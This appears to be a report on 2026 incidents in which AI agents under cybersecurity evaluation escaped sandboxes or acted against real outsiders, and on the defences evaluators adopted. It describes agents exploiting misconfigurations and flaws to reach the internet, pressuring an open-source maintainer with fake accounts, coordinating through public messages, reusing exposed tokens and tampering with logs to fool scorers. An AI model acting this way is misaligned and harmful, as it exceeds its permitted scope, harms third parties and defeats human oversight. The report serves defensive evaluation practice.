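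An outside evaluator can also spread a mistake. Three competing developers had similar failures because they all used Irregular, much as a flaw in one library can affect many products. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours for a round of testing, which can involve thousands of simulations or more. That leaves little time to verify each environment by hand, and each developer may assume that Irregular has done so.

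Other clients may have had the same problem. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, an Irregular spokesperson declined to say whether the three known developers were the only ones affected. Irregular's later account did not give the total number of affected developers.

### Internet access that evaluators allowed

UK AISI's incident had a different cause, because the institute had intended its agents to have internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models had to break into two simulated company networks and retrieve a flag. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet to download tools, as a human attacker could.

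The instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people, organisations or services. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code.

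The institute found no resulting real-world harm and no attempt to break out of the sandbox. The virtual machines protected the institute's own systems, but nothing comparable protected outsiders from the agents.

The open connection also weakened the separation between runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that a model from another developer had exposed. GitHub served much the same purpose as the message board in OpenAI's Artifactory server, even though UK AISI had put the agents in isolated machines.

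GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to use an outside service to make a server on its own test machine reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated network. The attempt failed, and there is no evidence that anyone contacted the server. Still, it shows that allowing outgoing connections can give outsiders a way in.

On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and no person or system was monitoring the agents' actions during the evaluation.

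UK AISI already closely restricted network access in its other evaluations. It says it had judged the risk of open network access in its hacking tests acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Open access was standard in these tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. They fell into four categories:

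- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetched web pages

Anthropic gave few details about the tasks, partly because the affected organisations had asked not to be identified. The incidents involved live web access, and the limits that failed were mostly restrictions on particular sites or tools. Anthropic found the cases in its own evaluations and internal use, described their impact as minimal, and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

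Even a simple web form can involve outsiders in a test. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip claiming it might have information about a homicide.

### What gave the agents access

The table shows whether the agent got past its intended limits through a software flaw, a wrong setting or internet access that the evaluator had allowed. An open connection counts as a wrong setting if the evaluator meant to close it.

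| Case | Intended containment | Main cause | Known harm to outsiders | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Container on a virtual machine | Wrong setting | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Containers without direct internet access | Software flaw | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic with Irregular, 2026 | Simulated network without internet access | Wrong setting | Stolen credentials, copied data and deleted records | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
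| OpenAI with Irregular, 2026 | Simulated network without internet access | Wrong setting | One compromised website | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| Meta with Irregular, 2026 | Sandbox without internet access | Wrong setting | One breached organisation | Not stated |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Virtual machines and instructions about scope | Allowed internet access | None found | Security alert about outgoing data |
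| Anthropic's October report, 2026 | Restrictions on sites and tools | Allowed internet access | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Anthropic investigated its own use |

A wrong setting was the main cause in four of the seven rows, allowed internet access in two, and a software flaw in one. The totals depend on what counts as a case:

| Way of counting | Software flaw | Wrong setting | Allowed internet access |
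|---|---|---|---|
| One case per row | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic's four incidents with Irregular counted separately | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| All of Irregular's cases counted as one | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Software flaws account for a minority of incidents on every count, but evaluators can't neglect them. An agent with an open internet connection doesn't need to look for a flaw. In the one 2026 case where evaluators had blocked direct internet access, agents got out through a zero-day they found in the package repository. If evaluators close the easy routes, there may be fewer incidents, but a larger share of the remaining ones will probably involve software flaws.

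According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, Mythos Preview built an exploit to reach systems outside its sandbox, then published details of what it had done. The table excludes this case because Anthropic had instructed the model to attempt the escape, although it had not asked it to publish anything. Including the case would raise the number of software flaws in the table from one to two.

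Several of the incidents came after an agent ran into a broken or seemingly impossible task. The container that o1 was supposed to attack had not started. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company, and Anthropic's research model began scanning the internet after it failed to reach its own target. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Many of OpenAI's agents had concluded that their ExploitGym tasks had no legitimate solution.

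The association is not a complete explanation, since UK AISI saw unsanctioned actions even in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Still, evaluators usually treat an unreachable target as a problem for the quality of the results. These cases suggest that it is also a security problem, because an agent that can't reach the right machine may look for another one.

### What a small, self-reported collection can show

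Apart from the o1 case, organisations published every disclosure in the table between 21 July and 9 October 2026. The events themselves were more spread out. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The cluster of reports therefore partly reflects when people started looking, and does not show that agents suddenly became much more dangerous in July.

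UK AISI's case is an exception because its security team caught the activity within about three days, without reviewing old records. More capable models may also have made such incidents more frequent during 2026. The disclosures are not enough to separate this effect from that of more searching, because nobody has published a comparable search of earlier years.

Early reports can also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, including those of the January incident. The July report on Opus 4.7 described stolen credentials and access to a database, but only the September report mentioned deleted records.

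Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A standard method for estimating a hidden total from two searches uses their overlap:

Estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both = (3 × 4) ÷ 3 = 4

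The result suggests Anthropic has found all its serious cases of this type. But the method assumes the searches were independent, and Anthropic designed the second after studying the four known incidents. Both searches also relied on AI models, which could overlook the same things. The numbers are also small, so the estimate is only mildly reassuring.

The search scanned for web addresses and public network addresses, which is a good way to find agents that reached the internet. It could miss an agent that took over an internal server and went no further, as OpenAI's agents did when they first gained control of Artifactory. Anthropic separately checked its recent internal evaluations of pre-release models for sandbox escapes. It found no case in which a model broke through its sandboxing tools to reach forbidden outside resources, but models had used various misconfigurations inside the sandbox.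 The table omits these misconfigurations because none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Victims cannot be relied on to report incidents. Both organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July were unaware that an agent had broken in. If the evaluator keeps poor logs and the victim notices nothing, an incident may never become known. Organisations that search thoroughly for incidents and publish the results can therefore look less safe than those that do neither.

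The published rates are also very different:

| Source | Runs with unauthorised access or actions | Runs examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in about 23,500 |
| UK AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 1 in about 12 |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in about 5 |

UK AISI's overall rate is more than 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only runs in which an agent broke into a real organisation, as a share of the runs in which Anthropic believed at the time that Claude could have reached the internet. UK AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, and it had deliberately given all its agents internet access and set them a difficult hacking task. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but does not publish the number of incidents or simulations.

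None of these rates applies to ordinary evaluations, because nearly all the serious cases came from hacking tests in which developers had disabled some of the models' safeguards, and several came from a single supplier. The collection is also a poor basis for ranking developers, since they examined different numbers of runs and disclosed different kinds of events.

The cases show that an agent can harm outsiders without any advanced exploit, and that an evaluator can fail to notice for months. One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure is possible, but judging how common it is would require evaluators to search their records using the same method and publish the results even when they find nothing.

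## Which defences the evidence supports

Organisations have drawn four lessons from these incidents. JFrog wants makers and customers to repair flaws faster. GitLab wants evaluators to narrow the services that agents can reach. The NCSC and OpenAI advise evaluators to assume any one barrier will fail and put others behind it. OpenAI is also trying to detect dangerous runs sooner and stop them. These strategies are compatible, but an evaluator has to decide which to adopt first.

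### Repairing flaws faster

JFrog argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. As an example, it says OpenAI was running a fully patched Artifactory server less than two days after "the first security event".

OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July worked against the flaw it was meant to fix. The company removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable token functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. According to OpenAI, agents obtained anonymous tokens from the rebuilt server on 9 July but failed in later attempts to use them to gain administrator rights. But by then they had already used a different flaw to reach the internet.

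JFrog does not say when the two days began. If they began with the investigation on the evening of 5 July, they ended only about four hours before agents were back on the internet. If they began with the alert of 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face was already over. Most other customers also waited longer. JFrog announced the fixed release on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI reported the token flaw.

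In the OpenAI incident, faster patching could have stopped only one step, the agents' use of a published kernel flaw on 19 July. Patching remains the best protection against known flaws, but reducing the number of services that agents can reach also lowers the risk from unknown ones. JFrog itself accepts that agents "require extra layers of defense" and advises customers to assume that agents will find and use anything accessible.

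### Narrowing the services that agents can reach

An allowlist names the only destinations that a program may contact. Administrators usually consider what data could leave through each one. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), they should also consider what the destination can reach, because an agent that takes it over gains the same connections. GitLab recommends four changes:

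- Block any function of a package repository that installing packages does not require, such as its administrative functions.
- Let the repository connect only to the package sources it serves.
- Look for unusual activity, such as long connections or large outgoing transfers.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

OpenAI's July repair resembled GitLab's advice to block unneeded functions. The repair failed to keep agents off the internet because they misused package fetching, a function the repository could not work without.

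Limiting the repository's outgoing connections would probably have worked better. The first outside page that agents reached on 8 July was an open-source project's bug tracker, which a package repository has no reason to contact. A separate firewall could have blocked that request regardless of which flaw the agents had found. The firewall has to be separate because an agent that controls the repository may be able to change the repository's own settings.

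Even a short list of allowed package sources leaves some risk, because strangers can upload files to many such sources. OpenAI's agents used someone else's account on an outside hosting service to store harmful packages and images, which Artifactory then fetched. If an evaluator's list had included that service, the firewall would have let those files through.

GitLab's analysis, published two weeks before OpenAI's full timeline, treats the forged token and the escape to the internet as parts of one break-out. OpenAI dates them 12 days apart, but GitLab's recommendations do not depend on the order of events.

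OpenAI has since gone further than GitLab recommends. It blocked agents' access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removed the server from the research environment. But high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached internet content if a task needs it. Agents reached Hugging Face through OpenAI's earlier web cache in May, so the new service needs the same scrutiny as a package repository.

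### Planning for each layer to fail

OpenAI now shares the NCSC's view that evaluators need several layers of isolation. It wants independent controls for preventing an attack, detecting it and limiting the damage.

OpenAI's new design puts high-risk code in virtual machines and restricts the network both at the sandbox and across the whole cluster. The company is also trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network limits. On 19 July, agents with control of a cluster created new entry points that might have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

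Extra layers help most when no single failure can bypass all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, and a 5% chance of getting around both through a shared service:

Chance of escape = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.10) = 6.0%

Adding a third barrier with the same 10% chance of failing would lower the overall chance of failure only to 5.1% if the shared service bypassed that barrier too. Removing the service instead would lower it to 1%. OpenAI's agents bypassed barriers through such a service, Artifactory, on 9 July.

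Products built for isolation can have flaws too. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security start-up AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for running code in isolation. The flaw could let an agent send data outside its approved network. Vercel had no fix as of 13 October. AIR had seen no evidence of exploitation but could not rule it out.

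Testing a sandbox once is not enough either. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service to get around it. It also points out that several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, but has not published results.

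These changes are expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A smaller evaluator would have less to rebuild but fewer engineers to do the work.

### Monitoring and stopping runs

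For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitors to read the model's written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

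If OpenAI had met both of these limits after the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, it would have paused the evaluation by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before agents read the company's cloud secrets.

UK AISI stopped its runs in July within about an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had by then gone on for three days. Because the delay was in detecting the activity, the institute has since added real-time monitoring.

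Stopping the agents may not end the danger. OpenAI's responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 repositories that the models had used for messages. The NCSC advises organisations to prepare to stop an agent's program, cut its network access and cut its connection to the model. According to Turner, the NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene.

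An agent may also attack the monitoring. Greenblatt found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs to make the scorer accept their cheating. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. The NCSC recommends storing logs in a form that nobody can alter.

These monitors also have weaknesses. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in a project published on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring.

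False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, an evaluation with 30,000 runs would produce about 30 false alerts. Responders may start to dismiss alerts, especially in hacking tests.

### OpenAI's tests after the event

OpenAI has tested some of its safeguards on the behaviour seen in July. It created an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the harness and system prompt from a released product, this rate could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI's product system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model, tell it to stay within bounds.

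The result suggests that evaluators can greatly reduce the danger with little effort, but it is preliminary. OpenAI chose the test after seeing the failure, and says only that the tendency "can drop" by this much. Its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness for Codex, its coding product, in another. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

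A hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a large evaluation. About 700 agents joined the July attack, so the same reduction, spread evenly, would have left about seven. Seven would have found it harder to attack Hugging Face, but one successful agent can share its discovery with others. The NCSC also warns against relying on instructions alone.

Evaluators would also need to know how the product's prompt affects scores. A prompt that makes a model more cautious could lead it to give up on legitimate parts of a hacking test, so the evaluator would underestimate the model's abilities.

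OpenAI separately tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permissions, on records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight both in this test and in its estimate that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both results are good evidence that the company could catch a similar attack if staff responded to the alerts, but much weaker evidence that it could catch one that looks different.

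### Six measures for evaluators

The table lists measures that evaluators can take themselves. The effects it gives are judgements about what would probably have happened. There has been no controlled public test of how any of these measures affects a capable agent's chance of escape.

| Measure | Probable effect on past incidents | Main cost | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build packages into images beforehand | OpenAI could have kept agents away from Artifactory | Agents cannot install unforeseen packages | None |
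| Give each run a read-only package copy | Agents could not have used the repository as a message board | More storage and servers | None |
| Use virtual machines instead of shared kernels | The kernel attack of 19 July would have been harder if Artifactory had run in one | More memory and more difficult access to graphics processors | Network controls held after agents took over a virtual machine |
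| Separate build and evaluation networks | Agents could not have poisoned the image cache through the package service | Duplicate services and slower updates | None |
| Issue short-lived credentials with narrow rights | Agents would have had more trouble taking over OpenAI's cluster | Extra engineering and renewals during long runs | None |
| Remove supporting services' routes to the internet | Agents could not have reached Hugging Face through Artifactory | Staff must load packages in advance | Network controls blocked an agent's direct connection |

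Building packages into images gives the strongest protection of the six against a faulty repository, because the agent has no repository to attack. The NCSC considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work. Building packages into images could also have helped UK AISI, which had given agents internet access partly so they could download tools.

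The drawback of running without a package service is that an agent may fail a task because nobody anticipated which library it would need. An evaluator can estimate this effect by running some harmless tasks with and without the service and comparing the scores. The loss is probably small for bug fixes in a familiar program and larger for open-ended research or hacking tasks.

Giving each run a separate copy of the packages preserves more choice. It would also prevent one agent from leaving messages or altered packages for another, even if agents could write to their own copies by mistake. Setting a shared server to "read-only" may not prevent this, since OpenAI's agents could store files even with reader credentials.

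Giving each run its own server need not take an impractical amount of storage. Runs can share one read-only base and keep any changes in temporary storage that the evaluator deletes afterwards. Separate full copies of a 500-gigabyte collection for 1,200 runs would fill 600 terabytes. An agent may still escape through its run's server if that server can fetch from the internet.

Virtual machines protect against many attacks on a shared kernel, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends them. Since 20 July, OpenAI has required small virtual machines for all work in the affected research environment. But its agents had exploited the kernel flaw of 19 July from a container that held Artifactory, not from an ordinary sandbox, so evaluators need to isolate supporting services as well as agents.

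With separate networks, one system downloads packages and builds images, and staff copy the finished images to another network where the agents run. This would limit what an agent could do with build-system credentials, such as those OpenAI's agents obtained on 19 July. The separation depends on correct settings. In UK AISI's Zero Energy network, a configuration error let models skip the outer machines.

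Short-lived credentials are comparatively easy to adopt, and METR's Hawk already uses them for connections to models. The NCSC also recommends a separate identity for each agent, which would show which agent sent a request. A proxy can add the credentials to requests so that the agent never sees them. None of this helps once an attacker has stolen the key that signs credentials, as OpenAI's agents did on 13 July.

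Removing the internet route from supporting services is probably the best first step for evaluators who still need a package server. It would have closed the route that led to Hugging Face, no matter which flaw the agents had found in Artifactory. Agents could still install anything loaded in advance, but staff would have to add missing packages on request, which could delay a run. This measure would not have helped in Irregular's environments, where agents had another way out, so evaluators also need to test every route before a run.

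### Reducing the motive to escape

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the OpenAI incident with Greenblatt, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if they have the same motives.

Defences that depend on complicated software having no undiscovered flaws are the most likely to weaken as models improve. A package server that was safe from last year's models may have flaws that next year's models can find. Removing the network connection is a more durable defence because it leaves no service at the other end to attack, though better agents may still find flaws in the software that enforces the separation.

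Training could reduce agents' motive to attack evaluation infrastructure. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it has not published evidence that this prevents such attacks. Evaluators can already check that tasks are solvable and give agents an accepted way to report any that are not. This takes little effort and also improves the test results, although it would not stop an agent that cheats on solvable tasks.

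### Guidance since July 2026

Cotra wants minimum standards for every developer. No official standard specifically for AI evaluation environments appears to have come out since July 2026.

The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August is for organisations building environments in which agents have considerable autonomy. That includes many evaluators, but the advice is not specific to evaluations. It sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access at the lowest to a locally hosted model with no external network at the strictest. Outside evaluators often cannot reach the strictest level, because developers rarely let them host a closed model.

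UK AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its evaluations, with support from the NCSC. It had paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and it resumed most evaluation activity around 1 October, nine weeks after it discovered the incident. On 12 October, UK AISI said it planned to work with industry to develop technical best practice.

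The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a brief on security practices for agents on 3 June, before the main incidents became public. As of 10 September, its *Publications* page listed nothing newer on the subject and nothing specifically about securing evaluation environments.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appears to have issued no guidance on evaluation environments since July. Earlier, it published examples of agents cheating in evaluations and described a tool for finding such cases in old transcripts. That work mainly helps evaluators judge whether a score is valid.

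Government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US had also issued joint advice in May, NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, for organisations that adopt agents. Those organisations can often choose a less capable or more restricted agent, but an evaluator measuring the limits of a new model's hacking ability cannot.
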